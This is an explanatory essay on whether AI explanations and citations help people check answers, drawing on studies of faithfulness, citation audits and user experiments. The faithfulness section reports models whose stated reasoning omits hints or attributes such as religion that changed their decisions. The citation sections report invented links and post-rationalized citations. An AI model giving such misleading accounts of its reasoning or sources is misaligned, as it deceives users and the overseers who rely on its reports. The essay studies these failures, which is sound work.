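### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and Kim and colleagues later found the same with chatbot answers. Fok and Weld argue that we should expect such results because an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify, which most explanations don't do.

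They illustrate this with highlighted text. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Suppose instead that an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reader would have to read the whole review to discover the mistake.

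Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the answers. A person and an AI together did better than either alone in all five cases where the explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public, so knowing the results may have influenced how they sorted them.

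One of the five positive results comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which directly varied the effort needed to check the AI's answer. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was wrong in a fifth of the test mazes. Some saw only its suggested exit. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

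In small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the route as without it. In large mazes (50 by 50), the route clearly reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the route saves. A small maze is so easy to solve that the route saves hardly any work, but in a large maze, following the route to check whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than finding the way out.

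When the AI instead gave the same route as a list of steps ("left, left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did without an explanation. In a further experiment, people relied on wrong suggestions less when a correct answer earned them more money. Overreliance therefore seems to be partly a decision about effort, and an explanation can change that decision by making the answer easier to check. Mazes are unusually easy to check, however, because anyone can see whether a route crosses a wall.

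Small changes to the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the AI must say which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that a route to the recommended exit wouldn't help, because it doesn't show how far away the other two are. Routes to all three would help. Even in the ordinary maze, a route through a wall proves only that the explanation is wrong, since the suggested exit may still be reachable another way.

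Mathematics provides the limiting case, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The derivatives of the formulas give a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can always undo the map. By July 2026, a counterexample from work with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

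To check a counterexample of this kind, a mathematician works out the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output. If they do, no formula can undo the map, because it would have to turn one output back into two inputs. This check doesn't depend on how the model found the formulas, so the conjecture would still be false even if the model had given a completely false account of its reasoning, or none.

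Most answers are much harder to check, and readers may lack the knowledge they need. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* treats explaining as a search for an idea that the other person already understands. If the explainer has N concepts to try, K of them shared with the listener, the average number of attempts needed to find a shared one is

N / (K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts, this comes to 100 attempts if the two people share nine of them and ten if they share 99. Both may reasonably give up before then, even if they are honest and want to succeed. The listener then has to decide whether to trust an answer they don't understand. This is a mathematical model, not an experiment, but it shows why an explanation that an expert could check in a minute may be useless to a beginner.

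### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The discussion so far hasn't depended on whether an explanation describes how the system reached its answer. Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes this quality, called faithfulness, from whether an explanation is understandable and whether it helps people achieve their goals.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. The explanation can leave out something that influenced the answer, or cite something that didn't. In the paper's example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and favours the woman. If her sex influenced the choice but the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, it is incomplete, even if she is very good at solving problems.

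Researchers usually test for this by changing the input and checking whether the stated reasons reflect the change. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a supposed expert's opinion. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reported unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without such hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

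Newer models vary widely in how often their written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, with Seed-1.6-Flash lowest and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale highest. Three automatic methods of judging the reasoning gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases, so the figures also depend on the method.

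Many users see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words like "professor" and "leaked". Models gave the answer the hint pointed to in 10,506 cases, and in 55.4% of these, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most open model in the other test, the figure was 92.5%. The method is crude, because words like "source" and "pattern" can appear in long reasoning for unrelated reasons. Even so, the result suggests that a model's reasoning can be fairly open about an influence that its final answer omits.

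Hints in quiz questions are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in decisions about imaginary people. The researchers asked seven models to screen job candidates, approve loans and admit students. Software created two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as sex, religion or the formality of the writing. The researchers looked for attributes that tipped decisions more often in one direction than the other, but that the models rarely gave as a reason.

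Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and it didn't cite religion in either explanation. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. A single reversal could be chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

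Every sex and ethnicity effect that Arcuschin and colleagues counted as unmentioned in the models' explanations favoured women or minority groups. The effects were small, typically 2 to 6 points, and the software may sometimes have changed more than the intended attribute. Most of the models date from 2025. But a rejected applicant could not have discovered these effects by reading the explanation, because they show up only when a model assesses the same application twice, with the attribute changed.

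There is also evidence that models' explanations of their own answers are worth reading. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Other AI models played the observers. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

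gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage by which explanations reduce an observer's errors, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This counts against Sarkar's view that a model has no special insight into its own answers, although it doesn't show that the model observes its own calculations.

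But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

These results are compatible with the loan experiment, because an explanation can be a good guide to most of a model's decisions and still omit a factor that changes four in every hundred.

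Another test is to supply the information that the model's explanation listed as missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between possible answers to quiz questions and explain why they had rejected one. A typical reason was that a film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence mentioning it and repeated the question. With one set of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not replicate with three other models. About 32% of the specific claims that a fact was missing were false, because the profile already contained it.

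Training might make stated reasons more faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning the factors that influenced its decision and leaving out those that didn't. It also reports that models trained only on examples struggled to state even the influences they had correctly identified. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves, and notes that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

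### When the real reasons matter

Faithfulness matters little for a fact that a reader can check elsewhere, such as Einstein's birthplace. Fok and Weld point out that it can still help regular users learn over time what the system does well. It matters more to developers, who need to know why a system fails before they can fix it.

A decision about a person is different mainly when it involves judgment. In the housing claim, a fixed rule determines who is entitled to support, so the refusal is wrong whether the system relied on the claimant's payslip or her postcode. She can win by disproving the stated reason, provided the office doesn't replace it with another.

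No such rule settles the loan application. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. She confirms that the figures are correct, which is the only check she can make. But if the bank's model would have approved her with the same debts had one sentence in her application been different, she still doesn't know why she was refused. She might spend a year paying off debts that were never the deciding factor. Hiring and university admissions have the same problem, since there are usually enough true facts about an applicant to justify either decision.

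An explanation, however detailed, can't show whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision. Before an institution presents those reasons to applicants as the real ones, it has to run tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues, changing one attribute at a time across many applications. These tests will find only the influences the institution thought to check.

For decisions that follow fixed rules, a more reliable solution is to let the stated reason produce the decision. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer. The program then accurately shows how the answer follows from the translation, although the translation may be wrong. The method doesn't work for open-ended judgments that nobody can write as a program.

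The benefits office could use a model only to read the payslip and claim form, and have a short program compare the income with the limit. The model might still miss the back pay. But the program could refuse the claim only if the income was above the limit, so a claimant who corrected the figure would remove the actual reason for the refusal.

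## How a source trail is built and where it breaks

A claimant who wants to correct an income figure first has to find out where it came from. The benefits office can link the figure to a payslip already on file. A chatbot that answers from the web has to search for documents for each question and link its answer to them. Suppose the woman with the back pay asks such a chatbot, "Does back pay count as income for housing support?"

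### From the question to the link

The system starts by retrieving documents. It may use an ordinary search engine, or it may search a fixed collection by meaning. For a search by meaning, software turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, then ranks the passages by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the question's:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

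Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a passage. The result is 1 when q and d point in exactly the same direction. "Back pay counts as income" and "Back pay does not count as income" would both score highly, because both are about the woman's question. A search like this is good at finding pages on the right topic, but a high score doesn't mean a page supports a particular answer.

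If the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer from what it learned in training and give no source. The search may also return a weak source. Journalists recorded many examples for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of four chatbots by the BBC and other members of the European Broadcasting Union. For instance, Perplexity based part of an answer about why people hate Tesla on a satirical column without mentioning that it was satire.

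Copied sources are harder to spot. Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page, which credited it to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in Le Monde. Pages that copy one another can also look like independent confirmation.

The system then selects passages, since whole documents are often too long to use. A passage can lose its meaning without the text around it. Suppose the regulations define monthly income as the total on the payslip, then exclude one-off payments in the next sentence. If the system selects only the first sentence, it will wrongly tell the woman that her back pay counts, even though it cites the correct regulation.

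The model writes its claims from these passages, but it can also add things it learned in training, or merge two sources into a statement found in neither. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the figures in the answer were in neither of the sources it cited. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

Each claim then needs a citation. A model that writes a web address from scratch can produce one that looks right but has never existed, much as ChatGPT invented court cases for the New York lawyers. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all made up addresses in the BBC/EBU study, sometimes on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed articles without explanation.

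Finally, the interface shows the reader a link. A link to an 80-page regulation is little help if the woman needs one sentence on page 52. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne found links that led to front pages, which it considered almost impossible to check. Some systems are more precise. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues note in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) that Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, locates the supporting text down to the character.

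Web pages also change. If the office raises its income limit in January and edits the page, a link from December will still open, but it will show the new limit and make a correct answer from December look wrong. To prevent this, the system has to save a dated copy of the passage when it writes the answer.

Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others.

| Failure | How to find it |
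|---|---|
| No source | Look for claims without a citation |
| Invented source | Open the link |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Compare the passage with the claim |
| Weak or copied source | Find out where the source got its information |
| Link to a whole document | Open the link, then search for the passage |
| Page that has since changed | Compare the page with a copy from the day of the answer |

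### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system can add citations while it writes an answer or afterwards. In the first method, the model receives the retrieved passages, each numbered, and puts the relevant number after each claim. In the second, the model writes the whole answer, then software splits it into claims, searches for a passage to match each one and attaches the best match.

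Adding citations afterwards also works for text that never had sources, including text written by a person, and a failed search is a useful warning that a claim may be unfounded. But the search starts from a finished claim and looks for support. If the chatbot has already written that back pay counts as income, the software may find an old forum post that agrees and miss the regulation that contradicts it.

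A model that cites as it writes at least has a chance to use the regulation, although it may still put the wrong citation number after a claim. In a 2025 comparison mentioned by Onweller and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between coverage (how much of the text gets a citation) and correctness.

### Correct citations that the system did not use

A citation that software adds afterwards may be correct, but it doesn't show what the model relied on to write the claim. The same problem can arise when a model cites while writing. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) For example, a model may know from training that Einstein was born in Ulm, write this without using any of the retrieved passages,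 and then cite an encyclopedia entry that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the entry supports the claim, but unfaithful because the model would have written the same thing without the entry.

In one experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control to an existing test and got a lower figure, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for right answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the model they were built on, and one did so slightly more. This is not surprising, since the reward for a right answer is the same whether the model read the fact or remembered it.

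An unfaithful citation can mislead people when facts change. Suppose the income limit rises from 1,500 to 1,600 euros, but the model still writes 1,500 from memory and cites the new regulations. Its earlier citations were correct only because the memorized figure happened to match the rules. A developer could test for this by changing the limit in the retrieved passage to an invented figure and seeing whether the answer changes.

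### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures describe how well the citations support an answer, regardless of what the model actually used to write it. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. If the chatbot gives the woman an answer with five claims and six citations, recall is a share of the five claims and precision is a share of the six citations.

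| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The income limit for two people is 1,500 euros a month. | Housing regulations | Yes |
| 2. The limit applies only to regular income. | Housing regulations | Yes |
| | Newspaper article about rents | No |
| | Forum post about tax | No |
| 3. Back pay is a one-off payment. | The office's guidance | Yes |
| 4. Claimants have 30 days to appeal. | The office's page on appeals | No, it gives 14 days |
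| 5. The office answers most appeals within a month. | None | |

The citations fully support claims 1, 2 and 3, and three of the six citations support their claim:

citation recall = 3 / 5 = 60%

citation precision = 3 / 6 = 50%

Claim 4 could do the most damage, because the woman might wait until the third week and lose her right to appeal. Its citation is to the right page, so she has little reason to suspect it.

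Either measure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. If the chatbot kept only the first citation, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. Adding citations doesn't necessarily raise recall. If the chatbot cited all five sources for every claim, and none of the added citations supported its claim, recall would stay at 60% and precision would fall to 12% (3 of 25).

Neither measure shows whether the answer is true. Claim 3 would count as supported even if the guidance were out of date, and claim 5 may be true even though it has no source.

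### What audits have found

Audits of AI search engines go back to at least 2023, when Liu, Zhang and Liang published *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. More recent audits also cover deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports with citations.

The BBC/EBU study covered ordinary chatbots. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers.

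The 31% includes answers without any sources, so subtracting it from 100% does not give citation precision. The wording of the questions may also have raised the figure. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which, according to the report, may be why Gemini so often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. The broadcasters also have a stake in how chatbots use their journalism. The EBU was still citing these results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although the chatbots have since moved to newer models.

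*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether web addresses cited by AI systems work. It counts a failed address as a real page that has gone offline if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has a copy, and as invented if it doesn't. Across ten systems, most from 2025 or earlier, 5% to 18% of addresses failed and 3% to 13% counted as invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may have been real.

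Knowing whether a failed link ever worked helps developers choose a remedy. About 65% of the failed links from OpenAI's research agent had once worked, which suggests that the agent needed a fresher search index. None of the failed links from GPT-4.1 had an archived copy, so the model may have been writing addresses without looking them up.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a tool for testing the links they cited, so they could correct their answers. The share of failed links dropped below 1% for all three, falling from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept using links that had failed. Invented links therefore seem to be a largely solvable problem for capable models.

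Mismatched sources are a more persistent problem than invented ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations from agents that answered biomedical research questions. Only about 35 (0.7%) were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones led to a paper that did not support the claim.

Onweller and colleagues found a much wider gap in web research. They had 14 models write cited reports on 130 questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Here are the results for four of the models.

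| | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who opened a few of GPT-5.4's links and skimmed the pages would nearly always find something relevant, and might wrongly conclude that the report was well supported.

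The last column may be too harsh. The judge failed a citation whether its support was missing or only uncertain. The software also assumed that a single citation at the end of several sentences was meant to cover all of them.

More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported their claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still opened and led to relevant pages. The figures for the two-call limit are less certain because those reports probably had few citations, but GPT-5.4's share also fell from 46% at 10 calls to 17% at 150.

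*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public systems with 303 questions in August 2025. Citation precision, which the paper calls "citation accuracy", was 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode but only 31.4% for its ordinary web search. This seems to contradict the finding that more searching makes citations worse, but the two modes probably differ in more than the amount of searching.

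The *DeepTRACE* figures warrant some caution. The language model's ratings of whether sources supported statements correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62). The results for Perplexity's research mode are also hard to reconcile. In its answers, 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, yet 58.0% of its citations were accurate.

Long lists of sources can mislead too. YouChat's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only about a third of them. In the BBC/EBU study, Perplexity listed nine links to the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. Perplexity used three of them, and the other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

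These audits show how often citations fail but not which step caused the failure. Many research systems divide the work among several agents, which pass on summaries of what they have read. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They took sentences written by each agent in three open-source systems and compared them with the material that the agent had received. They looked for four kinds of error:

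- The agent's material does not support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- The agent gave a citation, but it does not cover everything in the sentence.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In one system, MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in such summaries had an error. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the figure was 62.0% for summaries that combined all the documents from a search, and 70.8% for the notes that another agent wrote from them.

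The main agent, which assembles the final report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. About 31% of its errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. These percentages are approximate because the automatic method used to produce them matched human judgments on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues told the main agent not to use uncited material and gave it original passages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points. The modest gains support the idea that each round of summarising makes the source trail harder to keep.

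### Links to evidence and to calculations

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, show where sources contradict each other, and make their claims easy to check. A log of the agent's actions is not enough, because a list of the pages it opened doesn't show which sentence supports which claim.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a system that makes such links for questions about scientific papers. It works in three stages:

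1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model breaks each paper into short claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, software looks for sentences in the paper with a similarity above 0.75, and stores them as possible evidence together with the sentences around them.
2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer from the papers, and another breaks the answer into claims and evidence.
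3. The system picks out the papers' claims that are relevant to the question and pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing. It also flags evidence in the answer that has a similarity below 0.55 to the evidence from the papers.

A user who clicks on a claim in the answer sees the matching claim from a paper, with its evidence. Relevant claims that the answer left out appear on red cards, and a bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer included. Ordinary citations can't show omissions, because a citation has to be attached to something in the text. If the benefits office had a display like this for its regulations, the rule about one-off payments could appear on a red card next to the refusal.

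The matching can go wrong, since it depends on language models too. In tests with 50 samples from each of two datasets, *PaperTrail* found 62% and 88% of the claims on the reference lists. An answer took about 90 seconds. The system compares the answer with the papers after a model has written it, so a match shows that a paper supports a claim but not that the model used that paper.

Some claims rest on a calculation instead of a passage. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, give the example of a manager who asks a chatbot about visitors to an online shop. The chatbot replies that the biggest loss of South African mobile users comes between adding an item to the cart and starting to check out, "where 31.30% of users abandon their sessions". The chatbot can show its code, but the manager can't read code, and the figure combines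 results from separate parts of it.

The code shows that 67.3% of South African mobile users added an item to their cart and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% figure is the difference between the two, so it is a share of all South African mobile users. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of users with an item in their cart who gave up, which is 31.3 / 67.3, or about 46.5%.

Law and colleagues' technique links the figure to these steps. The chatbot builds a table using a fixed set of operations. Some select visits, such as those from mobile devices, and others calculate something about them, such as the share that reached the checkout. Each cell stores the steps and the results, and each result has its own identifier. When the chatbot writes a figure, it attaches the identifiers of the results it came from and any arithmetic that connects them, in this case a subtraction. The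 manager can then point at "31.3%" and see which visits the system selected, how many reached each stage and which percentage it subtracted from the other.

The system can also use the same table to check claims from elsewhere. If a report includes the claim that 10% of these users added an item to their cart, the system marks the 10% in red and shows the calculated figure, 67.3%.

A chatbot could still attach the wrong identifier, but the panel would then show a number that doesn't match the text. It could also calculate correctly from the wrong data, as the benefits system did when it counted the back pay, but a panel that lists the amounts in the sum should make this mistake easier to spot.

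## What people do when they can see the sources

A link under a chatbot's answer about back pay lets the woman who asked check it, but she has to open the link, find the right sentence and compare it with the answer. She may instead take the link as a sign that the answer is sound and read no further. Experiments have found people doing both, sometimes within the same experiment.

### Links under right and wrong answers

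Kim and colleagues asked each of 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half of the time. Half of the replies included an explanation, and half included three links. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

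| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participant correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last row averages participants' accuracy on right and wrong replies. It starts below 50% because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers were unusually tempting.

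Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. The improvement was modest. With sources alone, participants did only slightly better than a coin flip and still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit when the answer was wrong, but it also led people to accept more right answers. By a rough calculation from the table, if people reacted the same way to a better system, showing both would beat showing sources alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, participants would be correct in about 74% of cases with both and 69% with sources alone. Most current chatbots are well above 57% on everyday questions, so this experiment is a weak argument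 for leaving explanations out.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. Participants opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the kind of reply. When Theta was wrong, they gave the correct answer in 37.0% of cases where they opened a link, 24.2% of cases where they left the links closed, and 19.5% of cases without links. This doesn't prove that opening a link helped, because people who click may be more careful or already have doubts.

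People who opened a link under a wrong answer still got the question wrong 63% of the time. Kim and colleagues had checked that the linked pages were all real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate. But the links led to whole pages, so some readers may not have found the fact they needed. Real chatbots often cite pages that don't support their claims, so their users would probably do worse.

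Sources also reassured people about wrong answers. Participants' average confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale when a wrong reply came with links, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1%.

### An explanation that contradicted its own answer

Participants could sometimes catch an error without opening a source, because the explanation contradicted the answer. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered "yes", but its explanation gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Another wrong answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

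Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance when ChatGPT wrote the explanations, so those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways. But the contradictions plausibly caused the drop, since 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself.

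Even so, about seven in ten accepted an answer that the text below it refuted. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. That would help with errors like the one about Brazil, but not with the housing refusal, whose stated reasons don't contradict each other.

### Evidence in the same window

People checked sources much more often in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues than in the experiment with Theta. In the fact-checking experiment, half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and the evidence documents opened in the same window with one click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three never opened one. In the experiment with Theta, 45 of 308 people (15%) opened at least one link every time they had the chance.

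The documents were short and relevant. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. According to one document, this claim came from a misrepresented quotation. The original text said that a windmill on a bad site might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. This gap of about 38 percentage points is far larger than the 5-point gap for Theta's answers with sources, but the figures aren't directly comparable because participants here could choose "do more research" and turn a verdict down without committing to the opposite answer. Every group also had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions.

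The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance, but it did affect how much people read. In the group that saw only a restatement of the verdict and score, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those who read why the system was uncertain and 57% of those who read why it had reached its verdict. The extra reading didn't make the restatement group noticeably better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. This may be because the explanations given to the other two groups quoted key passages, so those groups saw some of the evidence without opening the documents.

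Convenience probably explains part of the difference between 64% and 15%, but the task may matter just as much. Fact-checking draws attention to evidence. When Warren and colleagues tested an early version that asked whether each claim was true, people concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI. The researchers then asked whether to use the AI's verdict instead, and limited people to five minutes per claim.

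People also check ordinary links more when someone is watching. Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues held video calls with 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. One participant accepted an answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then opened the sources and realised that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size. Warren and colleagues note that people clicked on links only about 7% of the time in the 2024 experiment on hedged medical answers, although health questions can have serious consequences.

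### Checking a source or being reassured by it

People may read an answer's sources to check it, or they may find the answer more credible simply because it has sources. Either response makes them more likely to accept a right answer, so researchers need to use wrong answers or bad sources to distinguish checking from unexamined trust.

| | Reader checks the source | Reader is reassured by its presence |
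|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good source | Accepts the answer | Accepts the answer |
| Wrong answer, good source | Rejects the answer | Accepts the answer |
| Irrelevant or broken source | Becomes suspicious | Accepts the answer |

Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources in the experiment with Theta may have helped more through the credibility of the linked sites than through their content, since so few people clicked. Participants could see the web addresses, including one for the CIA's World Factbook. But a respectable address should make wrong answers more acceptable too, and participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw sources. Some of them must have been checking, since 45 wrote in their comments that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it.

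Other participants did judge replies by appearances. Twenty-nine wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because a reply had no sources. Disagreeing for that reason would have led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) is the largest test of whether references reassure readers. As part of an experiment with 4,927 people, Li and Aral showed a representative sample of US adults text from Google's AI Overviews for nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw no references. Others saw either valid references or deliberately bad ones, with invented sources or broken links. References increased people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it, and it made no difference whether the references were valid.

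The experiment is strong evidence that references can raise trust even when nobody checks that they support the text. The effect was larger among people with less education. Participants rated the text instead of using it to make a decision, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the bad references would have caused.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had matched to the answer, while others got pages that the system had found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could hover over it to see the web address.

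People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants looked at a citation's address for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. When they looked at a random one, they trusted the answer about as much as people trusted answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73), so a random citation seems to lose its benefit once someone looks at it. This comparison rests on few answers, however.

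Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the citation's address may have caused them. Warren and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, while those who trusted it more relied more on its explanations. These correlations were fairly weak (−0.29 and 0.26), but they suggest that the people most at risk from a convincing error are somewhat less likely to check the evidence.

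Li and Aral report the opposite for clicking, since people who trusted AI search more also clicked more, possibly because they opened links to read more about the subject rather than to check the answer. Because people may click for either reason, a company can't tell from the number of clicks how often its users check answers.

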